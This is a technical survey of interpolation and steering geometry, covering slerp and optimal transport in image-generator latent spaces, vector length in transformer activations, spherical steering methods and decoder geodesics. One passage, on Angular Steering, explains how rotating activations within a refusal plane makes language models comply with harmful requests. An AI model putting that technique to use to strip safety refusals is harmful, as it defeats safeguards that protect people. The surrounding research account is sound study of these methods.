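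Suppose the prior is uniform between −1 and 1. The average of two entries is then near zero more often than near the ends, and 0.5 is at its 87.5th percentile. The prior's 87.5th percentile is 0.75, so 0.5 becomes 0.75. This replacement is an optimal transport map, which restores the prior with the smallest possible average change. For a Gaussian prior, the map divides the combined vector by √(t₁² + t₂² + …), where the t's are the weights of the vectors being combined. At the midpoint of two vectors, this multiplies by √2, which brings a length of 7.1 back to 10.

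Slerp restores the average length but makes the lengths of midpoints vary slightly too little. To see whether this matters, Agustsson and colleagues computed Inception scores, which are higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and the images are varied. They used 50,000 images for each score:

| Training images | Random draws | Straight, 2 vectors | Slerp, 2 vectors | Transport map, 2 vectors | Straight, 4 vectors |
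|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 7.90 | 7.12 | 7.89 | 7.89 | 5.84 |
| Icons | 3.70 | 3.56 | 3.68 | 3.69 | 3.45 |
| Bedrooms | 3.90 | 3.57 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.95 |
| CelebA faces | 2.05 | 1.71 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 1.46 |

These scores support White's claim much better than a few pictures could. Straight midpoints score 4% to 17% below random draws, while slerp and the transport map show no measurable loss. A straight average of four vectors has half their length, and the scores drop by up to 29%. CelebA, a dataset of faces, has the largest drop for two vectors, yet Agustsson and colleagues could hardly tell its straight and corrected rows apart. The classifier behind the Inception score was trained to recognise objects, not faces, so its scores may mean less for CelebA.

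The same reasoning applies to addition, which is closer to steering. Adding the difference between two draws to a third, c + (b − a), gives entries with a variance of 3, which in 100 dimensions raises the length from 10 to 17.3. Attribute vectors like White's mostly avoid this problem because averaging thousands of faces cancels out random variation. Small errors can also build up. When Agustsson and colleagues took repeated random steps through latent space without correcting the result, the pictures of bedrooms and icons became unrecognisable.

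Bodin and colleagues extend the correction to Gaussian priors with any mean μ and any covariance. For a combination y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, let α be the sum of the weights and β the sum of their squares. Then y has mean αμ and β times the prior's covariance, and the corrected vector is

z = (1 − α/√β)·μ + y/√β.

When μ is zero, this is the Gaussian formula of Agustsson and colleagues. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so the formula covers averages of many vectors and planes through latent space.

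To test it, Bodin and colleagues inverted 2,500 photographs from 50 classes, paired them within each class, and generated three images between each pair with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Accuracy is the share of generated images whose class a classifier recognised.

| Method | Accuracy | FID | Time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lerp | 3.9% | 199 | 0.006 s |
| Slerp | 64.6% | 42.6 | 0.009 s |
| Samuel and colleagues | 62.1% | 46.0 | 30 s |
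| Bodin and colleagues | 67.4% | 38.9 | 0.006 s |

Most of the improvement comes from slerp, and the exact correction adds less than three points of accuracy. The pattern is the same for averages of 3 to 25 vectors, where accuracy was 0.3% for the plain average, 44.6% after rescaling it to the right length, and 46.3% with the full correction. Images from averages of 10 or 25 vectors often looked blurry or distorted with every method.

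Samuel and colleagues reported that their method beat slerp. Bodin and colleagues ran the same code and found that slerp did better. They suspect that the earlier experiments used too few inversion steps. When they cut inversion to a single step, the method of Samuel and colleagues had the highest classifier accuracy for averaging, but its images were just the originals laid over one another. High classifier accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the images are useful.

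Dividing by √β is correct only for independent vectors. If a and b are the same vector, every point between them should be that vector too, but the correction makes the midpoint 41% longer. Leśniak and colleagues mention this flaw in the method of Agustsson and colleagues. Slerp avoids it by taking the angle between the vectors into account, so it is safer for vectors that are already similar.

### Changing the prior instead

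White also considered designing a prior for which straight lines would work, and Kilcher and colleagues built one. It samples the direction uniformly and the squared length from a gamma distribution that doesn't depend on the latent dimension d, so many training vectors are close to the origin. With a Gaussian prior, the KL divergence between the squared lengths of samples and of midpoints is (d/2)(1 − log 2), which grows in proportion to d. With the new prior, the divergence doesn't change with d.

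One experiment compared GANs trained on faces with the Gaussian prior and with the new prior, interpolating between points on opposite sides of the origin. With the Gaussian prior, the middle of the straight path produced garbled images, and the discriminator's average rating over 1,000 paths dropped sharply there. With the new prior, one face changed smoothly into the other through an ordinary-looking face. The new prior also reduced the error in vector arithmetic with attributes from 0.0075 to 0.0056.

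In this experiment, the discriminator's rating stayed level along the arcs, but the faces along them, though realistic, often looked little like either endpoint. Opposite points are a hard test for both paths because the straight line passes through the origin and the arc goes halfway around the sphere. Two random draws are only about 90° apart.

Leśniak and colleagues prove that no prior with a finite mean can solve the problem completely. If midpoints had exactly the same distribution as single draws, so would averages of four draws, eight draws and so on. But such averages converge on the mean, so the prior would have to produce the same vector every time. They propose the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean and where an average of draws has the same distribution as a single draw. However, it occasionally produces a draw with enormous entries, which gives a failed picture.

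Leśniak and colleagues also challenge the premise that the interior of the shell is unusable. They trained DCGANs on faces with a Gaussian prior and, contrary to Kilcher and colleagues, got recognisable faces near the origin, though these were noisy in 200 dimensions. The DCGANs could do this only late in training, and vectors that were much too long did give unrealistic pictures. They suggest that failures in the middle of a path may come from a weak generator or from stopping training too early. So even a GAN won't necessarily produce bad output from a region that had no training vectors.

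### Spheres in current image models

Slerp is still used, and some recent models are designed with a spherical latent space. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) encodes scenes as points on a sphere and finds smooth changes along the arc between two points. *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) uses slerp between the vectors that represent two classes of image, and *Balanced conic rectified flow* (2025) uses it during training to mix random noise into starting vectors. *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) tries slerp but settles on linear interpolation between closely related images.

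Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation*, build the arc into training. In flow matching, a network learns to move noise towards encoded images along a prescribed path, usually a straight one. They trained the same network in four ways:

| Encoded images | Path | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Straight | 26.35 |
| Unchanged | Arc, with length changing evenly | 27.26 |
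| Scaled to one length | Straight | 22.85 |
| Scaled to one length | Slerp | 20.55 |

Curving the path while leaving the encoded images unchanged made the result slightly worse. Scaling all the vectors to the same length accounts for 3.5 of the 5.8 points gained, and the other 2.3 come from using slerp with a sampler that stays on the sphere. With longer training, the advantage shrank to 0.8 points (8.35 against 9.15). That scaling also makes the decoder somewhat less accurate at rebuilding images.

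According to Meral and colleagues, the second version failed because vector length matters little to the decoder. An encoded image consists of many short vectors, one for each patch. When they replaced the length of every vector with the average over the dataset, the decoded image hardly changed for two of three encoders and remained recognisable for the third. Replacing the directions destroyed the image. A network that follows an arc between vectors of different lengths still has to learn to predict changes in length that have little effect on the image.

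## Vector length in transformer activations

The argument for slerp in image generators is that the prior gives nearly all latent vectors about the same length. Transformer activations have no prior, so a straight line between them does not necessarily pass through unusual lengths. Whether it does depends on the angles between activations and on how much their lengths vary, and both differ widely between language models.

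### How a straight line changes length

The midpoint of two vectors of length r has length r√((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine of the angle between them (1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles). At c = 0 the midpoint is 29% shorter than the endpoints, as it is for Gaussian draws. At c = 0.9 it is only 2.5% shorter, so slerp has almost no shortening to correct.

Steering by addition usually has the opposite effect. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, give the change in length when a vector μ of length 1 is multiplied by λ and added to h:

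‖h + λμ‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + (2λ μ·h + λ²) / ‖h‖²).

If μ is at right angles to h, μ·h is zero and addition can only lengthen the activation, by 12% when λ is half the length of h and by 41% when λ equals the length of h. Addition shortens h only if h points partly away from μ, and then rarely by much. When the cosine between them is −0.2, the shortest vector that addition can produce is 98% as long as h. Steered activations are therefore more likely to be too long, whereas White's problem was vectors that are too short.

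The result of slerp also depends on where the angles are measured from. Suppose the mean activation is (4, 0, 0), and that a = (4, 3, 0) and b = (4, 0, 3), both of length 5. Slerp from the origin has the midpoint (4.42, 1.66, 1.66). Subtracting the mean, applying slerp, and adding the mean back gives (4, 2.12, 2.12). Both midpoints have length 5, but they point in different directions. Slerp from the origin lengthens the part that all activations share from 4 to 4.42, and shortens the part that differs between them from 3 to 2.3. The spherical methods described below measure angles from the origin.

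### Cosines and lengths in real models

Two independent Gaussian vectors with 4,096 entries have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) plots how this range narrows as the dimension grows and uses it as a baseline for judging real models.

Real activations often point in similar directions, so interpolating between them shortens them only slightly. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.85 in the middle layers of every model it studied, across five model families. At a cosine of 0.85, a midpoint is about 4% shorter than its endpoints. In some layers of OPT and Qwen3 the average reached 0.99, where a midpoint is only about 0.25% shorter. However, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with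 Mean-Centring* (2023) reports much lower, though still nonzero, cosines in Llama 2 than in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

A high average cosine between activations can come from very few coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) examined GPT-2 and three other models with 768 dimensions. In the layers with the highest cosines, three dimensions typically accounted for more than 80% of the average, and in one layer a single dimension accounted for 99%. Two activations can therefore have a small angle between them and still differ in most of the other coordinates.

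Averaging also shortens vectors. If many activations of length r have an average cosine of c with one another, their mean has a length of about r√c. At c = 0.85 this is 92% of r, but at c = 0.2 it would be only 45%. In a model with low cosines, the centroid of a set of unrelated texts is far too short even before interpolation. Centroids of near-identical prompts, such as the weekday questions of Wurgaft and colleagues, should shrink much less.

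Length also grows with depth, because each block adds its unnormalised output to the residual stream, as *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) explains. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the average length at five layers and found that it grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. In that Llama model, a steering vector half as long as the average activation at the first of these layers would be only 6% as long as the average activation at the last. A model therefore has at most one sphere per layer, and a steering strength that suits one layer may be wrong for another.

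Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much lengths vary within a layer. They used ten collections of text and a layer three-quarters of the way through each model. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean length, for five of their seven models:

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
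|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

The first token of a prompt contributes a lot to the high figures for all prompt tokens. Its activation vector can be extremely long in Llama and Qwen models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B its length peaks at about 310 times the ordinary value, at layer 2. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma varies so much because it has extra normalisation layers after each block.

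For a Gaussian with 4,096 entries, the same percentage would be 1.1%, so even Llama's shell is about seven times as thick relative to its radius. This weakens White's argument considerably. The midpoint of two such Gaussian draws is about 29% too short, which is about 26 standard deviations. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even if two activations were at right angles, the same 29% loss would be less than 4 standard deviations, and in Gemma it would be only about half of one.

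### Why length matters despite normalisation

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, take the normalisation before each block as evidence that direction matters and length doesn't. But the model adds the block's output u to the original h, not to the normalised copy. If someone multiplies h by β, the result is

βh + u = β(h + u/β).

Lengthening an activation h and then adding an update gives a vector that points the same way as h plus a smaller update. For example, an update of length 5 at right angles to the activation turns it by 27° if the activation has length 10, 23° if it has length 12, and 14° if it has length 20.

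Lengthening an activation makes it harder for later layers to change its direction. This could help a steering edit persist, but it also weakens any corrections those layers make and dilutes the information they add from the rest of the text.

### Rotation within a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen replace addition with rotation. They compute a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests at many points in the network, and choose the vector most similar to the others as the refusal direction b₁. The main way in which these vectors differ across layers gives a second direction, b₂, which they set at right angles to b₁. Let p be the part of h that lies in the plane of b₁ and b₂. Steering to an angle φ then gives

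h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos φ · b₁ + sin φ · b₂).

The rest of h stays the same, and so does the length of h. Slerp between h and b₁ would turn all of h, but this method turns only p. If h has length 10 and p has length 2, the cosine between h and the refusal direction can't exceed 0.2 at any rotation angle. The method also edits the normalised copy of the residual stream that enters each block, so it changes the residual stream's length only through the blocks' outputs.

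Vu and Nguyen tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at every 10° around the circle, using 104 harmful requests. Every model refused often across one arc of angles and complied more often across the opposite arc, though the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. Scores on six small general benchmarks mostly didn't drop, except that Qwen 2.5 3B did worse between 160° and 280°.

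These results come from an adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point somewhat towards refusal. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, the models with at least 7 billion parameters stayed coherent, but the two 3B models often wrote nonsense, with refusal phrases in the wrong language. Rotation preserves length exactly, so a change in length at the edit can't be the cause. Vu and Nguyen attribute the incoherence to other concepts that share the plane of rotation.

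### Rotation towards the concept

You and colleagues turn the whole activation. Their μ is a difference of means between true and false answers, scaled to length 1, and the steered activation is

h′ = ‖h‖ · slerp(h/‖h‖, μ; t).

The method varies t from token to token. If θ is the angle between h and μ, then δ = −tanh(κ cos θ), which increases as h points further away from truthfulness. When δ is below a threshold τ, the method doesn't steer. Above τ, it sets t = α(δ − τ)/(1 − τ), so t is at most α.

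To justify preserving length, they point to a measurement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average activation lengths for true and false answers differed by less than 1%. This shows that length doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones, but it doesn't show that changing the length is harmful.

The second endpoint also differs from the one in image interpolation, where slerp ends at another latent vector that the generator can decode. Here, μ is a difference between two averages, not an activation. At t = 1, the activation becomes a pure truthfulness vector and loses all its information about the question. You et al. varied α on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, "true" and "informative" are the shares of free-form answers that judge models rated as such.

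| α | Multiple choice | True | Informative | True × informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% | 36.2% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.7 | 41.6% | 86.1% | 42.8% | 36.9% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

At full strength, the model almost never states a falsehood because it rarely gives the user any information. Vector length is the same in every row, so preserving it doesn't prevent oversteering.

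With settings tuned for each method, rotation did better than addition. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average of three multiple-choice scores rose from 38.2% to 53.2% with rotation, but only to 40.5% with Panickssery and colleagues' addition method. The combined score for free-form answers rose from 48.2% to 54.6% with rotation and to 49.7% with addition. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the combined free-form score rose from 74.4% to 77.8% with rotation but fell to 68.0% with addition.

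Other choices had larger effects on free-form answers. In a separate test on Llama, rotating two layers instead of one raised the combined score from 52.2% to 73.9%. In the main comparison, rotation also has a token-by-token gate that plain addition lacks. You et al. also tested rotation without the gate, and it still beat addition in multiple-choice accuracy by 8 to 10 points while disrupting the activations by a similar amount. That test doesn't isolate the effect of length, because rotation and addition also turn individual tokens by different amounts.

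*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports a similar advantage in safety steering, where a length-preserving version handled harmful prompts better than a matched additive one. However, another group re-tested Spherical Steering and got mixed results.

### An optimal bridge along the sphere

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports the re-test and proposes a third method on the sphere. A single vector μ sends every activation in the same direction. The new method instead starts with two sets of activations, desired and undesired, and finds a way to move one set onto the other.

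Their answer is a Schrödinger bridge. Imagine particles that wander at random over a sphere. Among all random processes that begin distributed like the undesired activations and end distributed like the desired ones, the bridge is the one closest to this aimless wandering. In practice they approximate it in four steps:

1. Scale all example activations to length 1 and compute the distance along the sphere between each undesired and each desired example.
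2. Find weights for the pairs that favour short distances while using every example equally.
3. For a new activation, use these weights and its distance to the examples to compute an average pull towards desired examples, minus the average pull towards undesired ones.
4. Take several small steps along the sphere, recomputing the direction each time, then restore the original length.

If x is the scaled activation and w is the chosen direction perpendicular to it, a step of angle Δ gives cos Δ · x + sin Δ · w. The result stays on the sphere, as with slerp, but the path can bend because w changes from step to step. Steps are smaller for activations that already point towards the desired behaviour, and a second control reduces or stops steering when a prompt is unlike the examples.

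The table shows the combined TruthfulQA score, true × informative, for four models:

| Model | No steering | Addition | Spherical Steering | Optimal bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.9% | 63.2% | 60.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 61.0% | 63.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8% | 67.7% | 61.4% | 69.7% |

Preserving vector length is not enough to make rotation reliable. Spherical Steering, which rotates activations without changing their length, beats addition only on Llama, and on Qwen it scores below the unsteered model. When used to reduce toxicity, it raised Qwen's perplexity from 22 to 68, while addition raised it to 28. Addition did worse on Falcon, where perplexity was 76, compared with 22 for Spherical Steering.

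The bridge has the highest average score on every model. An otherwise identical version in flat space did worse on Llama, which is some evidence for using the sphere. But much of the benefit may come from deciding when to steer. Dalili and colleagues gave several methods the same gate, which weakens steering on unfamiliar prompts. All of them, including plain addition, then kept nearly all of their accuracy on school mathematics and general knowledge, and the bridge's lead over Spherical Steering on TruthfulQA with Llama shrank from 4.6 points to 1.9.

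Lengths varied by only 2.5% to 7.3% in these four models, but Dalili and colleagues measured this only on TruthfulQA. Aparin and Gaintseva measured more broadly and found variation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ranging from 5% on biomedical questions to 13% on news articles. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that the sphere may not suit every architecture or layer.

### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva set out to test whether preserving length helps. They write an activation as

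x = r(c·s + √(1 − c²)·v),

where r is its length, s is the steering direction, c is the cosine between x and s, and v is the direction of everything else in x. This lets them change c and r independently. They compare six methods:

| Method | Preserves length | Gives every token the same cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Addition of a fixed vector | No | No |
| Addition, then rescaling to length r | Yes | No |
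| Addition with a strength chosen for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a fixed cosine | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Rotation to a fixed cosine, then multiplying the length by β | No, unless β = 1 | Yes |

The experiments used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The concepts were truthfulness (from TruthfulQA), positive sentiment (from SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (from CivilComments). Each steering vector was a difference of means from 256 pairs of examples. The measures of damage were the steered model's perplexity on 200 ordinary Wikipedia passages and its accuracy on 300 exam questions.

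Their first result supports the spherical methods. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from the full activation, from the activation scaled to length 1, and from its length alone. Scaling to length 1 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Classifiers given only the length were between 45% and 58% accurate, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This was true even of Gemma, whose activation lengths vary widely.

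The second result goes against them. To reach a target cosine γ by addition, each token needs the strength

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c).

The result points in the same direction as rotation to γ, but its length is r√((1 − c²)/(1 − γ²)). For an activation that starts at right angles to s, the result is 5% longer than r at γ = 0.3, 15% longer at 0.5 and 40% longer at 0.7. At low targets, the two methods performed about equally. At high targets, preserving length through rotation did more damage, raising perplexity much more and reducing accuracy on the exam questions further.

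To confirm this, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the direction fixed and varied only β. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in the intended concept's score.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Concept, β = 1.0 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
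| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

Vector length matters most at steering strengths too high to be useful. At a cosine of 0.7, a 20% increase in length cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, but perplexity was still 83.5 times its normal level, so the model was badly damaged at either length. The concept score also improved less than at 0.5. At 0.3, steering achieved most of the available benefit, and changing the length barely affected perplexity.

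Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length sets how much information an activation can hold. Under this hypothesis, which they don't test, strong rotation gives most of a fixed length to the concept and leaves less for the context, while a longer vector has room for both. The hypothesis can't fully explain what happens in the next block, because normalisation gives that block the same input whatever the vector's length.

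The size of later layers' updates relative to the activation offers another explanation, also untested. Rotating an activation from a right angle with the concept direction to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks the context, meaning everything except the concept component, by 29%, while addition leaves it at its original size. After addition, the context is therefore larger relative to what later layers add, so those layers, whose input is now distorted, have less influence on the result.

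One comparison doesn't fit either explanation well. Rescaling activations to their original length after ordinary addition also changes only their length, but it made little difference to the results, possibly because adding a fixed vector barely turns the first token's very long activation, whereas setting a target cosine turns it as far as any other. Rotating every token's activation by a fixed angle also turns the first token's as far as the others. At high strengths, this rotation raised perplexity much more than rescaled addition, although both preserve length.

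In another test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept both length and cosine fixed and rotated only v, the rest of the activation. Rotating v by 0.2 radians (about 11°) raised perplexity by 22% to 23% on average, and by 32% to 43% when the rotation followed the directions in which activations vary most. A path can therefore have the right length and the right amount of the concept and still damage the context.

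The study used one layer per model and one kind of steering vector. The largest β tested, 1.2, worked best at high strengths, so the ideal length at those strengths may be greater.

### Slerp between token embeddings

Some language models interpolate between two known vectors. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of identical mask tokens and replaces them with words over many steps. It represents each token at its input with a vector called an embedding. In a variant called soft-masking, a position that stays masked gets a blend of the mask's embedding and an average of the embeddings of the most likely words, so the model can use a tentative guess in the next step.

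In *Lost in Interpolation*, Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026) replaced the straight blend with slerp in a model with 169 million parameters. The model seemed well suited to slerp because the embeddings of common and rare words had nearly the same length, and the angle between the mask and the predicted words stayed at about 73°. They trained each version for 7,000 further steps and generated text in 256 steps. They judged the text by its perplexity under GPT-2 Large and by MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing on a scale from 0 to 1.

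| Version | Perplexity of generated text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| No blending | 66.2 | 0.018 |
| Lerp | 62.5 | 0.023 |
| Slerp | 53.7 | 0.035 |

Slerp also gave the lowest perplexity and the highest MAUVE with 64, 128 and 512 steps, though all the MAUVE scores were close to zero.

The loss of length probably doesn't explain the gap. The models learned how much of the predicted words to mix into the mask embedding, and the average weight was 0.03 with lerp and 0.056 with slerp. For equally long vectors 73° apart, lerp at 0.03 shortens the mask embedding by about 2% and turns it by about 1.7°, while slerp at 0.056 turns it by about 4.1°. The slerp model may have done better because it received more of its own predictions.

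For two vectors, rescaling the linear interpolation (lerp) blend follows the same arc as spherical interpolation, but at a different pace. Nigam and colleagues argue that rescaling wouldn't be enough because it would not follow the arc. They also changed how the most likely words are averaged. A comparison with rescaled lerp, using the same average and angle of turn, would show whether the spherical path itself makes any difference.

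## Curvature and shortest paths in image generators

Slerp keeps latent vectors at their usual length, but its formula doesn't depend on the generator. Equal steps along the arc can therefore barely change the picture in one place and produce a different picture in another. Some researchers instead measure a path's length by how much the picture changes along it, and look for the shortest path.

### Path length and the pullback metric

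Let γ(t) be a path through latent space, with t running from 0 to 1. A Riemannian metric G(z) is a matrix that puts a price on every small step: a step v from the point z costs √(vᵀG(z)v). Adding up the steps gives the length of the path,

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ √(γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t)) dt,

where γ′(t) is the velocity. If G is the identity matrix everywhere, this is ordinary length, and the shortest path is a straight line.

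Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, take G from the decoder. Let g be the function that turns a latent vector into an image. A small step v changes the image by about J(z)v, where J(z), the Jacobian, lists how fast each pixel changes with each latent entry. The squared size of the change is

‖Jv‖² = (Jv)ᵀ(Jv) = vᵀ(JᵀJ)v.

When measured with the metric G = JᵀJ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian, the length of a latent path equals the total distance the decoded image travels in pixel space. G is called the decoder's pullback metric, and a geodesic is a locally shortest path under it.

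*Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (Hauberg, 2018) gives a reason to distrust Euclidean distances between latent vectors. Suppose we rotate every latent vector of a trained VAE about the origin by an angle that depends on the vector's length. The rotated vectors still follow a standard Gaussian. If the decoder first undoes the rotation, the new VAE fits the data exactly as well as the old one, and the training objective doesn't favour either. But the straight line between the latent vectors of two faces now passes through different faces. A path through the same images has the same pullback length in both VAEs, because that length depends only on the images.

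Every latent path, whether a straight line, an arc or a geodesic, decodes to images on the generator's output surface, the set of all images the generator can produce. A geodesic covers less distance on that surface, but its images will still be unrealistic if the part of the surface it crosses contains no realistic ones.

### A worked example

Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, illustrate the idea with a saddle-shaped surface. A decoder with two latent entries and three outputs can produce it exactly:

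g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁² − z₂²).

The rows of its Jacobian are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2z₁, −2z₂), so JᵀJ has 1 + 4z₁² and 1 + 4z₂² on the diagonal and −4z₁z₂ in the other two places. The table compares two paths from (−3, −3) to (3, −3):

| Path | Length in latent space | Length on the output surface |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.0 | 19.5 |
| Straight to the origin, then straight to the end | 8.5 | 8.5 |

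On the straight path, the third output falls from 0 to −9 and then returns to 0. On the path through the origin, z₁ and z₂ always have the same absolute value, so the third output stays at 0. Even at the starting point, the metric makes a small step to the right 6.1 times its latent length, but leaves the length of a diagonal step towards the origin unchanged. The true geodesic rounds off the corner at the origin and is a little shorter than this path, but it can't be shorter than 6, the straight distance between the two decoded endpoints.

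Shao and colleagues trained a VAE on 50,000 points from this surface. The geodesic between the same two endpoints was about 35% shorter on the output surface than the decoded straight line. This reduction differs from the table's because the VAE learned its own latent coordinates and only approximated the saddle.

A geodesic satisfies a differential equation, but solving it requires second derivatives of the decoder and a matrix inversion at each point. Shao and colleagues avoid this by replacing the path with a chain of points z₀, z₁, …, z_T and minimising its energy,

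E = (T/2) · Σ ‖g(zᵢ₊₁) − g(zᵢ)‖².

Minimising the length itself would leave the spacing of the points undetermined, because sliding points along a curve doesn't change the curve's length. Squaring the steps favours equal ones: two steps of 5 contribute 50 to the sum, while steps of 1 and 9 contribute 82. The procedure is:

1. Space the points evenly along the straight latent line and fix the two ends.
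2. Decode every point.
3. For each inner point, compute g(zᵢ₊₁) − 2g(zᵢ) + g(zᵢ₋₁), which points from its decoded image towards the midpoint between its neighbours' images.
4. Multiply this by Jᵀ to convert it into a latent direction, and move the point a little that way.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the points stop moving.

In the saddle example, suppose the chain has one inner point, at (0, −3). It decodes to (0, −3, −9), while the midpoint of its decoded neighbours is (0, −3, 0), so the third output has to rise, which at (0, −3) means moving z₂ towards zero. Moving the point to (0, −1) cuts the sum of squared steps from 180 to 28. But one inner point is too few, because the energy is computed from straight jumps between decoded points. These jumps add up to 7.5 here, while the surface path through (0, −1) is 9.3 long. Shao and colleagues divide their image paths into ten steps.

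*Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2022) represents the path as a smooth curve with a few adjustable parameters and replaces the squared distance between outputs with the KL divergence between output distributions. Using the KL divergence extends the method to decoders that output probabilities for categories, as a language model does for its next token.

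### Decoder uncertainty

The decoder of a VAE can output two numbers per pixel, a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z), so that a generated image is

f(z) = μ(z) + σ(z) ⊙ ε,

where ε is random noise with one independent entry per pixel, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For a fixed ε, the Jacobian of f is J_μ + diag(ε)J_σ. In the product of this matrix with its transpose, the mixed terms contain ε, which averages zero, and the last term contains ε², which averages one. Arvanitidis and colleagues thus obtain the expected metric

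E[G] = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ.

The second term adds length to a path wherever the decoder's uncertainty, σ, changes. If σ rises steeply where the training data end, crossing that edge adds a lot of length, so short paths avoid it. Because the term depends on how fast σ changes, it adds no length in a region where σ is high but constant.

In an ordinary VAE this wall is often missing. The network for σ is trained only near the data and gives arbitrary values elsewhere, and many public VAEs fix σ at 1, which makes the second term zero. Arvanitidis and colleagues instead model 1/σ² as a sum of bumps centred on clusters of training vectors. Away from the bumps, 1/σ² falls close to zero, so σ becomes large.

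To test the resulting distances, they trained VAEs on three sets of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 1,000 images per digit, and let a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sort the latent vectors into groups. The table gives the F-measure, which is 100% when the groups match the digits perfectly:

| Digits | Straight-line distance | Geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
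| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

The evidence that geodesics give better interpolations is weaker because it consists of a few printed examples. With a VAE trained on images of the digits 0 and 1, the straight path switched abruptly from one digit to the other, while the geodesic changed the shape more gradually. A VAE trained on video frames gave similar results. Random walks under the new metric also stayed near the data for much longer than ordinary ones.

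Hauberg argues that the uncertainty term is necessary. In his test case, 200 data points lie on a ring in a two-dimensional latent space, and the correct shortest path between two of them follows the ring. A smooth decoder fills the hole with a smooth surface, even though it has no training data there. The path across this surface is shorter than the path around the ring, so without the uncertainty term, the geodesic cuts through the hole.

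Some decoders make geodesics even more likely to cross empty regions. If the output approaches a constant far from the data, J approaches zero there, and movement adds almost no length to the path. Hauberg calls such regions "teleports". A decoder that changes rapidly wherever data are missing would keep geodesics on the ring, but training normally favours smooth functions because they are more stable.

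Hauberg compared estimated geodesics with the true arcs. The first column of numbers is the Hausdorff distance (the largest gap between two curves), averaged over many pairs of points. The second column is the correlation between the lengths of the estimated and true paths.

| Model | Gap from true path | Correlation of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder without uncertainty | 2.83 | 0.975 |
| VAE with an ordinary network for σ | 2.83 | 0.975 |
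| VAE with σ rising away from the data | 0.79 | 0.983 |
| Gaussian process | 0.86 | 0.997 |

A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Both models whose uncertainty grows this way roughly recover the arcs. The ordinary VAE does no better than the autoencoder, because its network interpolates σ smoothly across the hole. Hauberg compares this to taking accurate temperature readings at the two poles and concluding that the temperature at the equator is known just as accurately.

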